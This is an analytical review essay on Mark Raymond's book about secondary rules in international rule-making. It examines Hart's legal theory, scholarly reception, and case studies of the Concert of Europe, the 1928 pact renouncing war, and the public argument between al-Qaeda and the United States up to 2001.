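# Mark Raymond's Social Practices of Rule-Making in World Politics

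## The argument: rules about how rules are made

Mark Raymond's *Social Practices of Rule-Making in World Politics* (Oxford University Press, April 2019) examines how states and other international actors make, change, interpret and apply rules. Raymond, a political scientist, argues that they do this by following other rules about who may propose a change and how, and that a proposal made in the accepted way is more likely to succeed. His evidence comes from four episodes in international security: the Concert of Europe after the Napoleonic wars, the 1928 treaty renouncing war, the public argument between al-Qaeda and the United States, and the United Nations talks on state conduct in cyberspace.

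Raymond is an associate professor of international relations at the University of Oklahoma. He began the project at the University of Toronto, where he received his doctorate in 2011, and his conference papers are a fair guide to the order in which he developed it. He presented "Secondary Rules in World Politics" in Saskatoon in May 2007, a paper on the great powers of 1815 to 1822 that November, one on the interwar ban on war in 2010, and one on al-Qaeda in late 2011. He did not present a paper on international law in cyberspace until 2016, after several years of work on internet governance. This order matters a little when weighing the evidence, because Raymond formed the theory on older diplomacy, and the cyber case is therefore the book's closest thing to a test on material that had not helped shape it.

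### What constructivists had left open

Raymond writes as a constructivist, a member of the school of international relations theory that explains politics by shared ideas, rules and identities as well as by material power. Alexander Wendt, one of the school's founders, gave the standard example. Five North Korean nuclear weapons alarm the United States more than five hundred British ones because Americans understand the two countries differently. Constructivists therefore have to explain how people change shared understandings, and they have proposed many mechanisms. The simplest is persuasion, in which one party argues another into a new view. In socialization, newcomers adopt the standards of a group they have joined or want to join. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink coined "strategic social construction" for calculated campaigns to change what others want or think proper. Contestation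 is dispute over what an accepted norm means or where it applies. In localization, a term from Amitav Acharya, local actors rework a foreign norm to fit their own beliefs.

Each of these mechanisms is supported by good case studies, but Raymond argues that the field lacks clear knowledge of how they relate to one another and of how actors know when and how to use them. A government that dislikes an existing rule might propose an amendment, offer a new reading of the old text, gather a few friendly states into a separate agreement, or break the rule and defend the breach. Diplomats choose among such options every week and seldom seem confused. In *Review Essay 56* (2021), his review for the online scholarly forum H-Diplo, the University of Connecticut political scientist Miles Evers recalls a colleague answering "Nobody knows" when he asked how rules, norms, practices and habits relate to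 one another.

Whether states accept a new rule depends partly on how it is proposed. Suppose two governments each want to outlaw the same weapon. One circulates a draft treaty at a conference that states have convened for the purpose, and the other simply announces that the ban already binds everybody. Most foreign ministries would take the first seriously and reject the second outright. A familiar explanation of why some proposals succeed is "fit", the idea that people accept a new norm more readily when it agrees with ideas they already hold. That is reasonable, but it can't explain the difference here, because the two proposals have the same content and so fit existing humanitarian ideas equally well.

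### Hart's distinction, and his doubts about using it here

Raymond turned to the philosophy of law. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart divided rules into two kinds. Primary rules require, permit or forbid conduct. Secondary rules are about the primary ones. *Is International Law a Hartian Legal System?* (Pavel 2018) summarises Hart's view that, in a developed legal system, secondary rules guide officials in recognising, changing and interpreting primary rules.

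Hart reached the distinction by imagining a small society with only primary rules. It would have three problems, and Hart matched each with a type of secondary rule. Its members would have no agreed way to settle disagreements about whether something was a rule; a rule of recognition sets the criteria for a valid rule. They could not deliberately repeal an old rule or introduce a new one, and would have to wait for custom to change; rules of change give somebody the power to do both. And nobody would have authority to decide whether a person had broken a rule, so quarrels would drag on; rules of adjudication give somebody that authority.

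Evers illustrates primary and secondary rules with two treaties. The example of primary rules is the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its parties to develop, test, possess or use nuclear weapons, or to threaten their use. The example of secondary rules is the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out how states adopt, consent to, interpret, amend and leave treaties, and when they may attach reservations. Under one of its articles, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent, which is why the nuclear-armed states, which had boycotted the 2017 negotiations, could say that the ban did not bind them. A single treaty can contain both kinds of rule. The nuclear ban, for example, also excludes reservations and requires a two-thirds majority of its parties for amendments.

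The Vienna Convention has few provisions on adjudication. It gives a party the right to take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only over norms so fundamental that no treaty may override them. Gaps like this lay behind Hart's scepticism about international law. He noted that it had no legislature, no courts with compulsory jurisdiction and no centrally organised sanctions. In a passage quoted at the start of the philosopher David Lefkowitz's *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?*, he also thought it "indeed arguable" that international law lacked a unifying rule of recognition. He concluded that the rules between states were "not a system but a set of rules", a phrase Lefkowitz quotes in a later essay. Hart did not deny that they were law. He held that they bind states and resemble domestic law in function and content. According to *International Law: System or Set?*, on the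 legal blog EJIL: Talk!, the analogy failed in form.

Many international lawyers now think Hart was wrong. Jeremy Waldron called his claims "simply preposterous", and international law does have procedures for making treaties, identifying custom and submitting disputes to judges. Hart wrote before the Vienna Convention existed, though his critics tend to reply that states had such procedures in the 1950s too. Lefkowitz defends Hart by arguing that a legal order is primitive in Hart's sense chiefly because it lacks a division of labour in which specialised officials identify, alter and apply the law for everybody else. A society could have some secondary rules and still be primitive in that respect.

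Raymond does not need to settle this dispute, because his explanation requires only analogues of Hart's secondary rules, meaning procedures that participants in world politics know, expect one another to know, and appeal to when they argue. It does not require a unified legal system, officials, or a master rule of recognition. Some of these procedures are legal and written down, like the Vienna Convention. Others are diplomatic custom, such as an expectation that the states most affected by a decision will be represented when others make it. Because this notion is looser and no court will certify that a procedure meets it, the analyst must show, case by case, that a given procedure had this standing with the people concerned.

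### How the explanation works

Raymond borrows three parts of his theory. He takes the two levels of rule from Hart, and his account of what a rule is from Nicholas Onuf, who treated the whole of international relations as a matter of "rules and rule" in *World of Our Making*. Onuf, who brought the word "constructivism" into the field in 1989, traced rules back to speech. People assert, request, demand and promise things, and when others keep responding in the expected way, what was said becomes a general standard. On this view, a rule need not be law, and it exists only through people stating it, invoking it and answering one another. This suits historians, who can study those exchanges in letters and minutes.

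The idea of a practice comes from Emanuel Adler and Vincent Pouliot's 2011 volume *International Practices*, which set off much of what scholars call the "practice turn". They define a practice as a socially meaningful pattern of action, such as drafting a communiqué or chairing a committee, that people can perform well or badly in the eyes of others. Performing it well depends on "background knowledge", which Adler and Pouliot understood broadly as all of a competent performer's know-how, much of it unspoken. Raymond narrows the term to knowledge of the secondary rules when he applies it to the practice of making rules.

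Raymond argues that participants in world politics, while pursuing their ordinary aims, are always also taking part in a continuing practice of making, interpreting and applying rules. This practice has its own procedures, which serve as what Raymond calls an "instruction manual". A government that wants a rule changed learns from them whether to propose an amendment or argue for a particular interpretation in that setting, whom to consult beforehand, and whose agreement it needs. Other governments use the same procedures to judge the proposal. They ask whether the sponsor had standing to make it, whether it went to the right body, and whether everyone entitled to a say has had one. A proposal that passes these tests is harder to dismiss, because a government that dislikes its content can no longer credibly object to how it was made.

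Raymond makes a fairly ambitious causal claim that secondary rules help explain the form, process and timing of changes in international rules, and whether attempts at change succeed. He does not claim that secondary rules explain what governments want.

If governments judge proposals partly by procedure, two predictions follow. First, sponsors should defend their proposals, and opponents should attack them, on procedural grounds as well as on the merits. Second, other things equal, proposals that follow the accepted procedure should succeed more often than proposals that do not.

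Neither prediction requires anybody to be sincere. A foreign minister may care nothing for procedure and invoke it only to sink a rival's plan, but the tactic makes sense only if he expects others to give the objection weight. Cynical use is therefore compatible with the theory, and with Raymond's notion of procedural competence, which means skill in using secondary rules to advance one's own proposals and block those of others. The possibility of insincerity does weaken the first prediction as evidence, though. Procedural talk takes little effort, so diplomats might produce it out of habit while deciding everything on other grounds. A transcript full of points of order would look the same either way, so only the second prediction can distinguish this possibility from Raymond's theory.

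Evers welcomes the narrowing of background knowledge to secondary rules because he had found the original concept vague, and because rules that people state and argue over give researchers something definite to look for. But if all competent diplomats know the same secondary rules, the rules alone cannot explain why one diplomat outmaneuvers another. That also takes unspoken know-how, such as a sense of timing and a feel for which objection a tired committee will accept, and the narrower definition leaves this out. Raymond needs shared rules to explain why procedural moves work at all, and unequal skill to explain who gains from them, but he defines the rules much more sharply than the skill.

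### The risk of circularity

A practice is something people do well or badly in the judgment of others, which makes the second prediction hard to test. A historian might judge a diplomat competent because the other delegates accepted his proposal, and then explain their acceptance by his competence. If the delegates had refused, the historian would have called the performance incompetent, so either outcome would appear to confirm the theory.

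To test the theory, the historian has to measure competence independently of the outcome, and Hart's account of rules offers a way to do this. For Hart, a rule differs from a habit because people treat a departure from it as a good reason for criticism. The historian can therefore establish which secondary rules were in force from earlier treaties, rules of procedure, and complaints that participants made in previous disputes. The historian can then judge whether a proposal was proper under the rules in force when it was made, without considering how others responded. This makes the theory refutable, because Raymond would be wrong if properly made proposals failed as often as improper ones.

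Even so, the qualification "other things equal" makes the theory hard to disprove. When a properly made proposal fails, a defender of the theory can always point to another difference, usually a powerful state's interests. The strongest evidence would come from pairs of proposals with similar content but different procedural standing. Raymond believes the rival alliances of 1815 are one such pair, and his case depends more on comparisons of this kind than on quotations in which statesmen mention procedure.

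Power can also make procedure look more influential than it is. Strong states did much to write the procedures of international politics, and they employ the largest staffs of lawyers and diplomats. Their proposals will tend to be well made and will tend to succeed, but they may not succeed because they are well made. Cases in which a weak party wins by procedure, against the wishes of stronger ones, are therefore better evidence that procedure matters than cases in which a great power wins.

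A subtler form of the problem arises when the secondary rules are unclear. Two governments may each insist that correct procedure favours them, and others will treat the winner's reading as correct from then on. A historian who consults only later accounts will therefore find that the winner followed the rules. A workable remedy is to rely on what the parties and bystanders thought before the result, and to acknowledge cases in which they had no settled view.

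### Why security cases

Raymond chose four cases about war, peace and great power rivalry rather than easier ones such as trade law or internet standards bodies, where everybody expects procedure to matter. Evers calls the four cases "hard" ones for the theory because the conventional wisdom in security studies is that material national interests matter much more than procedural scruples. The reasoning is that if procedure matters even where rival theories expect its effect to be negligible, it probably also matters in less contentious areas.

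The inference is reasonable but limited. A hard case tests a theory only where the rival theory predicts something different. Realists, who explain international politics by power and interest, can explain why a great power follows correct procedure when it has nothing to lose by doing so. Stronger evidence would be a great power accepting a worse outcome, or going to visible trouble, for the sake of procedure. The selection also leans towards occasions when governments, and in one case a militant movement, were openly arguing about rules. The four cases are important to the leading states and institutions of the international system, which is why Raymond chose them, but they cannot show how often states settle security questions with no regard to rule-making.

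### How scholars have received it

Stephen Pampinella, of the State University of New York at New Paltz, reviewed the book in the political science journal *Perspectives on Politics* in November 2019, seven months after publication. Evers's essay for H-Diplo followed in April 2021. Onuf's praise on the jacket carries less weight than either, because publishers solicit endorsements to sell books.

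Evers is sympathetic to the book, and perhaps was predisposed to be. In 2020 he had published an article defending the relevance of norms in what he called an age of practice, and he takes Raymond to show that norms, rules and practices are complementary concepts. He also thinks the book contributes to the study of power. Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall had defined institutional power as one actor's indirect control over another through the rules and procedures that stand between them. Evers says most work on the subject has looked at who holds influential positions in international organisations and who sets the agenda, whereas Raymond examines the skill that gets some actors into those positions. This seems right, and it is the part of the theory that applies most widely, because it explains weak states' successes without assuming that strong states have become high-minded.

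In a footnote that deserved more room, Evers wonders whether rule-making practices are what the sociologist Ann Swidler calls anchoring practices, which structure other practices and make them possible. If they are, Raymond has found a practice more basic than most, and a change in the secondary rules should unsettle much else.

Raymond has been the theory's most persistent user. He extended it to international law in the cyber domain in a 2021 article, and he and the researcher Justin Sherman have used it to explain what they call "authoritarian multilateralism". In *The U.N. passed a Russia-backed cybercrime resolution*, a December 2019 article in the *Washington Post*, they warned that authoritarian governments can also practise and master the skills of global rule-making. A proposal can follow the proper procedures and still be bad.

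Evers makes three criticisms. First, he would like a theory of how secondary rules themselves change. Second, all four cases come from the modern era of sovereign states, although Raymond notes that earlier eras, such as that of the city-states, had very different secondary rules. A comparison across eras would show whether different secondary rules produce different ways of making rules. Third, Evers finds that the book "promises but under delivers" on its starting question. Raymond suggested that attention to secondary rules would help establish when actors turn to processes such as contestation, localization, or outright rejection of a norm, but he never explains which secondary rules go with which process.

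The complaint is fair. Raymond's theory gives a reason why diplomats are not at a loss when they set out to change a rule, but it does not yet allow an observer who knows a forum's procedures to predict which means they will pick. To do that, it would need propositions that link particular secondary rules to particular mechanisms. For example, one might expect a body that decides by consensus to reward persuasion, since a single unconvinced member can stop everything, and a body that decides by majority to reward the patient collection of votes. Where a treaty is very hard to amend, governments that want change should put their effort into reinterpreting it. Researchers could test such propositions across dozens of institutions. Raymond is more modest in his concluding chapter than in his opening one, and says that his work sheds light on how scholars might compare the mechanisms and investigate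 when each applies.

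## The Concert of Europe and the 1928 ban on war

In Raymond's two earliest cases, governments mostly agreed on how to make rules but disagreed, sometimes badly, about what the rules should be. Both cases are well documented, and scholars have offered serious rival explanations for the Concert in particular.

### What the powers built after Napoleon

Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia defeated Napoleon in 1814 and wanted to prevent France or a revolution from overturning Europe again. Their arrangement, the Concert of Europe, had no permanent staff and hardly any written procedure. In *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, a 2017 paper for the RAND Corporation, Kyle Lascurettes finds four basic rules in the Concert's treaties. The most powerful states had a special status and would settle the terms of peace. They would change Europe's political and territorial order only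 together, and meet periodically to deal with disputes. From 1818 they would also look favourably only on conservative governments. Raymond calls this great power management, an arrangement that gives the strongest states special rights and duties in keeping international order.

Several of these rules are secondary rules, because they set out who may change the settlement and how. The powers made them using older secondary rules they already shared. Under those rules, a treaty bound a sovereign only if he had consented to it. Envoys with proper authority negotiated and signed treaties, and their governments ratified them. Every great power also expected a say in any general settlement of Europe. Evers, who wants a theory of how secondary rules change, could start here, because the powers used ordinary treaty-making to write new rules about who made the major decisions.

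At Chaumont in March 1814, the four allies promised to make peace with France only as a group and to keep their alliance for at least twenty years. The Vienna Final Act of June 1815 combined many separate territorial bargains into one treaty and set up a commission for navigation on the Rhine, which Raymond notes is now the world's oldest intergovernmental organisation. In November 1815, the allies renewed the Chaumont commitments as the Quadruple Alliance and added a promise to meet at fixed periods. Congresses followed at Aix-la-Chapelle, Troppau, Laibach and Verona between 1818 and 1822.

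### The Tsar's proposals

Alexander I of Russia wanted a much broader agreement. In September 1815 he persuaded the rulers of Austria and Prussia to sign the Holy Alliance, a short declaration in which Christian monarchs promised to treat one another as brothers and help one another. Most of Europe's rulers later signed it too. The British Prince Regent declined, saying the constitution did not let him sign such a document without his ministers.

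He returned to the idea at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, when Russia proposed a broad form of collective security, a general union whose members would guarantee one another's borders and governments. Prince Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, and Viscount Castlereagh, his British counterpart, replied by pointing to Chaumont and its renewal in 1815. Those treaties bound four named states to act in defined circumstances, chiefly French aggression, and otherwise left each sovereign the right to decide what to do. Castlereagh added that a general guarantee made sense only if Europe first had a common government able to enforce justice on all its kings, which no one was proposing.

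Alexander gave way. The powers admitted France to their meetings, quietly reaffirmed the old alliance against it, and agreed to discuss another state's affairs only at that state's invitation and with its participation. Metternich and Castlereagh had relied on treaties Alexander had signed, which he could not disregard without weakening his own claim to a say in Europe. They had hardly needed to argue that his scheme was dangerous or that Russia would dominate it. Their use of the treaties is the kind of procedural competence Raymond has in mind, and he rates Metternich as the more skilful of the two.

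Raymond also compares the Holy Alliance with the Quadruple Alliance, which he considers similar in substance, and argues that procedural rules help explain why the Tsar's version failed. But the two are less alike than his argument requires. The Quadruple Alliance named an enemy and specified how many troops each member would send. The Holy Alliance did neither, and Lascurettes reports that historians today largely regard it as empty. One could reply, with some justification, that treaty practice demands precision, but then procedure and content are no longer separate causes. The argument of 1818 is better evidence, but even then, a plan that required general consent would have failed once Britain and Austria refused it, whatever grounds they gave.

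Metternich's handling of Naples is more telling because he took so much trouble over procedure. In 1820 a revolution forced King Ferdinand to accept a constitution, and Austria had enough troops to reverse it. Castlereagh wanted Austria to act alone, under its own treaty with Naples. But Metternich took the matter through two congresses, had the powers invite Ferdinand to Laibach, and sent the army in after the king had disowned the constitution. Going through the congresses was also prudent, because Alexander had insisted on one and Metternich did not want Russia against him.

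### Talleyrand's seat at the table

The allies came to Vienna in 1814 intending to settle the important questions among themselves. Prince Talleyrand represented defeated France, which could not threaten them with an army, but he could appeal to the peace treaty of May 1814, in which the allies had promised a general congress of all the powers that had fought in the war. When they invited him to a meeting and showed him a paper that referred to the four "allies", he asked whom they were still allied against, now that they had made peace. He denied that four states could decide on behalf of a congress that had not yet opened. They withdrew the paper, and a committee of the eight states that had signed the peace, including France, took formal charge of the proceedings.

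Evers considers this the best illustration of Raymond's argument, because a materially weak state gained equal status by exploiting procedure. But the May treaty had a secret clause, which France had also signed, under which the allies would settle the balance of power on principles "determined upon by the Allied Powers amongst themselves". Correct procedure therefore did not support only Talleyrand's position, and he won partly by making the public text count for more than the secret one. The liveliest accounts of the meeting are also his own, which further complicates the example.

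The second complication is timing. The committee of eight had formal standing, but the four allies kept making the main decisions without France until January 1815. By then Russia's claim to Poland and Prussia's claim to Saxony had split them so deeply that Britain and Austria signed a secret defensive treaty with France. Branislav Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, credits this near-war with bringing France into the inner circle. Procedure therefore got Talleyrand into the formal negotiations in October, but he joined the main decision-making only because the allies quarrelled. Without his formal place, he would have been badly placed to profit from that quarrel.

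### Maps, promises or procedures

Slantchev argues more broadly that the powers kept the peace because the territorial settlement made it in their interest to do so. He calls the settlement a self-enforcing equilibrium, meaning that no state could gain by departing from it alone, given what it expected the others to do. On his account, a threat deters when the state making it would want to carry it out and could do enough damage by doing so. At Vienna each power obtained roughly what its military strength entitled it to. That satisfied Britain and Russia, the two strongest, while any French move eastward or Prussian move in Germany would have harmed enough neighbours to provoke resistance. He sees no need to explain the peace by statesmen having learned new norms, and he describes their meetings as often bitter.

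Jennifer Mitzen disagrees. In a passage that Lascurettes quotes from her *Power in Concert* (2013), she points out that the leaders themselves did not expect the new map to keep the peace, which is why they put an article on consultation into the alliance of November 1815. In her view, their public commitment to manage Europe together mattered most, because it meant they had to give one another reasons in a shared forum, and this restrained them.

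Much of the disagreement between Slantchev and Raymond arises because they explain different things. Slantchev explains why the great powers did not fight one another for four decades, and Raymond explains why their cooperation took the form it did between 1815 and 1822, so both could be right. They do conflict over how much the meetings and their rules mattered, and evidence could help resolve that.

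If Slantchev is right, restraint depends on interests and capabilities and should continue whether or not the powers meet. The regular congresses ended after Verona, but the peace lasted until the Crimean War of the 1850s, which supports his view. Mitzen needs cases in which a state promised in conference to consult and then gave up a gain it could safely have taken. The Greek revolt of 1821 is a promising candidate. Russia had ample pretext to attack the Ottoman Empire, which lay outside the Vienna settlement, and Slantchev himself says that the other powers could do little beyond pleading with Tsar Alexander. Alexander nevertheless held back, although his successor went to war in 1828.

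Beyond matched pairs of proposals, the best evidence for Raymond would be a private letter in which a minister admits that a proposal suits his country but opposes it because of how its sponsor made it. Public protests about procedure are weaker evidence because they fit all three accounts. Historians should also look outside the conference room. Glenda Sluga's *The Invention of International Order* (2021), as the *Review* in E-International Relations describes it, shows salon hostesses bringing diplomats together and pressing them to compromise. Such influence is hard to trace to anybody's secondary rules.

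### From Briand's offer to Kellogg's treaty

The 1928 treaty renouncing war, usually called the Kellogg-Briand Pact, began as a French attempt to improve relations with the United States. In April 1926 the two governments had agreed that France would repay its war debts in 62 annual instalments, but a year later France had still not ratified the agreement. On 6 April 1927, the tenth anniversary of America's entry into the First World War, the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, publicly offered the American people a pact under which the two countries would never fight each other. The American government was unenthusiastic. *Coolidge Opposed to Plan by Briand to Outlaw War* (1927), a newspaper report of 3 June in the Jane Addams Digital Edition, describes the secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, as "too busy" even to look at the proposals.

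Briand sent a draft on 20 June anyway. In one of its two main articles, the parties condemned recourse to war and renounced it as an instrument of national policy towards each other. In the other, they promised to settle all disputes peacefully. American officials saw a trap, because such a promise to France alone resembled a defensive alliance. If France went to war for its allies in eastern Europe, the United States would already have promised not to fight it, no matter how the French navy treated American ships. But the American peace movement loved the idea, so Kellogg could not simply refuse.

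On 28 December 1927 Kellogg accepted the principle and proposed that France and the United States offer the treaty jointly to the other powers. This put Briand in the same difficulty. France had promised to defend several allies and might have to use force under the Covenant of the League of Nations, and a general renunciation of war could forbid both. Briand replied on 5 January 1928 that the two countries should sign first and that the pact should cover only wars of aggression. Officials in Washington took this as a rejection, according to *Renouncing War*, a press report in the Papers Past collection.

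Neither man, however, wanted to be the one who killed a peace treaty. *Time* magazine called the whole exchange "diplomatic bean bag". William Castle (1928) recorded in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Herrick)* that when Kellogg asked on 2 February whether France was refusing, the French ambassador, Paul Claudel, answered "emphatically in the negative" and said France merely wanted Kellogg to consider its other obligations. On 27 February Claudel asked whether a breach by one party would release the others. According to Spencer Phenix's (1928) *Memorandum* of the conversation, Kellogg treated the point as mainly a matter of drafting and saw no objection in principle.

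Kellogg made his best move on 13 April when, with French approval for the procedure but not the text, he sent a draft to Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan together with the entire Franco-American correspondence. In the covering note to London, among the official papers held by the National Library of New Zealand, the US government described the first two articles as "practically identical" with Briand's. It also asked any government that could not accept the draft to specify the changes it needed. Briand could hardly attack articles so close to his own. France circulated an alternative draft with six reservations, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *From April 3 to May 3* (1928) reported, but it was now one of several governments commenting on an American text.

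The reservations ended up outside the treaty. The British government replied that the draft did not exclude self-defence, which Kellogg had called an inalienable right, and that no addition was necessary. When France still hoped to attach the American explanations to the pact, Kellogg told Claudel that he could not put them in a preamble or a formal exchange of notes, because he would then have to submit them to the Senate. Kellogg wrote in his telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Herrick)*, that his public declarations should be enough. He did add a line to the preamble denying the treaty's benefits to any state that went to war, which met Claudel's concern about breaches.

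On 27 August 1928, fifteen states signed the treaty in Paris and the United States invited others to join. More than sixty governments eventually did. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty for the renunciation of war as an instrument of national policy* collects 135 documents on the negotiation and 62 on later adherence.

### How much procedure explains

Raymond claims that neither government set out to ban war generally. Each used procedure to make the other drop the matter or accept a bad bargain, and this manoeuvring led to a treaty that both ministers came to embrace. The correspondence supports most of this. We can't tell from diplomatic notes whether the ministers were sincere by the end, but the theory does not depend on it.

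It is less clear which secondary rule constrained Briand. Evers writes of rules "mandating multilateralism", but no such rule barred the two-party treaty Briand wanted. States often signed such treaties, and France and the United States signed one on arbitration in February 1928, during this correspondence. Briand's problem was that he had praised a principle in public and could not decently refuse to extend it. That looks more like Mitzen's public commitment than a rule about treaty-making.

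Secondary rules explain the form of the pact much better. The pact needed Senate consent, which gave Kellogg both a reason and an excuse to keep the text short, so the exceptions went into letters whose legal force was uncertain. In August, Kellogg said that the interpretations in these letters were not part of the pact. Some lawyers replied that interpretations nobody had objected to were as binding as the text. The governments therefore agreed more on how to conclude a treaty than on what counted as part of it.

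### Tokyo and Moscow reply

Raymond emphasizes the Japanese and Soviet responses because both states were relative newcomers, and the Soviet government had renounced much of the existing international order. If they too knew how to answer a treaty proposal, the procedures must have been widely understood.

Japan's answer of 26 May 1928 was conventional. The Evening Post's *Anti-War Pact* (1928) reported that Japan accepted the American draft, said that the pact must protect self-defence and existing commitments, and suggested leaving both points out of the text. Britain had taken the same position on self-defence a week earlier. Japan also cared enough about procedure to object, before ratifying, to the phrase in which the parties renounced war "in the names of their respective peoples", because under its constitution the emperor made treaties in his own name. It declared that the phrase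 did not apply to Japan and ratified in July 1929, the last original signatory to do so.

The Soviet Union complained that nobody had asked it to take part. In August 1928 Georgy Chicherin, the foreign commissar, told the press that he thought the pact was aimed at his country but that his government was still most anxious to sign, according to the report *Left Out* in Papers Past. Moscow announced its adherence within weeks, and in February 1929 it signed a protocol with several neighbours to bring the pact into force among them early. When Washington reminded it of the pact later that year, during its fighting with China in Manchuria, the Soviet government defended itself just as adeptly. It replied that the treaty made no state its guardian, and expressed surprise at receiving advice from a government that refused to recognise it.

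These replies are good evidence that procedural knowledge had spread widely, but weak evidence that it restrained anybody. In April 1928, a month before it replied, Japan was already using the exception it wanted to preserve. Its government justified sending troops to the Chinese province of Shantung as "self-protection", in a statement that Charles MacVeagh forwarded in *The Ambassador in Japan (MacVeagh) to the Secretary of State*.

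### A rule that states broke and kept

Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931 and Germany invaded Poland in 1939. Pampinella objects that Raymond leaves open how Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany justified breaking the rule. The obvious defence is that Raymond's theory explains how states agree on rules, not whether they obey them. It doesn't imply that a properly made rule will stop a government determined on conquest. The pact also had no means of enforcement, so a state could accept it with little risk.

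This defence is sound, but it does not fully answer the objection. Raymond counts interpreting and applying rules as part of rule-making, and he expects states that depart from accepted practice to deny it or justify themselves. The justifications of the 1930s therefore fall within his subject, and some of them support his account. Japan called its occupation of Manchuria self-defence and never declared war, and Germany staged a Polish attack on a radio station before invading. Both governments chose to present aggression in terms the rule allowed. However, both had also left the League by the end of 1933, and a theory of procedure ought to explain what happens when a state that knows the procedures well decides to abandon the main forum for them.

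The ban survived them, and Raymond sees it in recognisable form in the United Nations Charter of 1945, in which states prohibited the threat or use of force except in self-defence or when authorised by the Security Council. *The Shifting Meaning of War and Peace*, an essay in the journal Humanity, argues that outlawing war had encouraged governments to fight wars without calling them wars. The Charter's wording closes that gap by prohibiting "force" instead of "war". How much credit the pact deserves is disputed. A sceptical critic in Reviews in History places the real break of the interwar years at the founding of the League. That view is less of a problem for Raymond than for the pact's greatest admirers, because he treats the pact as one part of a system of rules that states had been building since the late nineteenth century.

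## Al-Qaeda and the United States, 1996 to 2003

The UN Charter allows states to use force in self-defence, and between 1996 and 2003 both the United States and al-Qaeda said they were defending themselves. They disagreed about who may claim that right, who decides whether the claim is valid, and whom the defender may then kill. Raymond uses their public argument as a case of rule-making between parties with no common procedure. The case begins with Osama bin Laden's declaration of jihad in 1996 and ends with the American intervention in Iraq in March 2003, because debate then turned mainly to the legitimacy of that war.

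Bin Laden's quarrel with the United States began when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. He offered to protect Saudi Arabia with his network of Arab veterans of the Afghan war, but the Saudi government declined and asked for American troops. By 1996 al-Qaeda had settled on the United States as its main enemy, according to *From Words to Deeds* (2022), the Geneva Academy's study of how the group interprets the laws of war. Al-Qaeda blamed American power for keeping the region's authoritarian governments in place.

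### Two procedures for justifying war

Islamic law developed through the work of jurists, who derived rulings from scripture and earlier scholarship. They often disagreed, and no single body could settle their disputes. A jurist who wanted others to accept a ruling had to cite respected authorities and show that the facts fitted their categories. In classical doctrine, a ruler normally decided on war, and the duty to fight fell on the community as a whole. But if an enemy invaded Muslim land, the duty fell on every able individual. Al-Qaeda had no ruler's authority and regarded most Muslim governments as apostate, so its case depended on calling the war defensive.

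The Bush administration based its arguments on the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict, which governs how parties fight and treat prisoners. States make most of this law and judge one another's claims under it.

| | Al-Qaeda | The Bush administration |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use force | Every able Muslim, once an enemy has invaded Muslim land | A state that has suffered an armed attack, and states helping it |
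| Sources of authority | The Quran, the Prophet's sayings and classical jurists | The Charter, other treaties and custom |
| Whom the defender may attack | Americans and their allies, civilian or military | The attackers and those who harbour them |
| Who judges the claim | Muslim scholars and believers | Other states, especially in the Security Council |

### The fatwa of February 1998

Al-Qaeda's best-known statement of its case reached the London newspaper *Al-Quds al-Arabi* by fax, according to the US government's translation, *Text of Fatwa Urging Jihad Against Americans* (1998). Of the statement's five signatories, only the secretary of a Pakistani association of religious scholars signed with a title that suggested any standing in Islamic law. Bin Laden had studied business and economics, and Ayman al-Zawahiri, leader of an Egyptian jihadist group, was a surgeon. The other two led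 militant groups in Egypt and Bangladesh.

*Jihad Against Jews and Crusaders* (Bin-Ladin, al-Zawahiri and colleagues, 1998) took the form of a legal ruling. It alleged that American forces had occupied the Arabian Peninsula for over seven years, that the United States had devastated Iraq, and that the United States was doing all this partly to serve Israel. It called these acts a declaration of war on God and on Muslims. It then cited several jurists, including the medieval scholars Ibn Qudama and al-Qurtubi, for the rule that jihad becomes an individual duty when an enemy destroys Muslim countries. It therefore concluded that every Muslim who could do so must kill Americans and their allies, "civilians and military", in any country.

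The last step goes well beyond the authorities they cited. They quoted jurists on the duty to repel an invader, but none on killing civilians far from the invaded land. As the Geneva Academy explains, early jurists disagreed about which men an army could attack, but consistently protected women and children. They also expected a Muslim who entered non-Muslim territory under a pledge of safety to do no harm there. Ibn Qudama himself held this. Many modern scholars treat a visa as such a pledge, and the hijackers of 11 September 2001 had entered the United States on visas.

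A letter to the American people attributed to bin Laden, which circulated in November 2002, answered objections to killing civilians by arguing that Americans shared responsibility for their government's wars because they elected it and paid its taxes. Al-Zawahiri later defended the attacks with a similar argument, under which hardly any adult in a democracy would count as a civilian.

The Geneva Academy reports that most mainstream Muslim scholars and institutions rejected these conclusions. Egypt's grand mufti and the imam of Mecca's Grand Mosque denounced the 2001 attacks. The Saudi grand mufti, Abdul Aziz al-Shaykh, called them "gross crimes and sinful acts". Militants could dismiss such men as servants of the governments that appointed them, and state control had damaged the standing of official clerics. But scholars outside government also contradicted al-Qaeda. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, a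 prominent jurist with close ties to the Muslim Brotherhood, argued that Muslims abroad must honour the terms of their visas.

Al-Qaeda's claims were therefore one disputed use of Islamic jurisprudence. Hoisington (2013), in *Doctrines of Equivalence*, says that rules which had mainly limited targeting for centuries had become an instrument of al-Qaeda's violence. Most qualified judges in the tradition the signatories appealed to rejected the fatwa, partly because the signatories lacked authority and misused their sources. Raymond would expect such a badly made proposal to fail, although many of those judges would surely have rejected mass killing however learned the defense.

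### The letter of October 2001

On 7 October 2001, the day the United States began bombing Afghanistan, the American ambassador to the United Nations, John Negroponte, wrote to the president of the Security Council. His letter, which the Council circulated as *Letter dated 7 October 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (2001), opens by citing Article 51 of the Charter. That article preserves a state's right to defend itself against armed attack and requires it to report its defensive measures to the Council. Negroponte reported that the United States was acting in individual and collective self-defence. He said it had "clear and compelling information" that al-Qaeda, with Taliban support, had played a central role in the September attacks, according to the copy published by the State Department's International Information Programs (2001).

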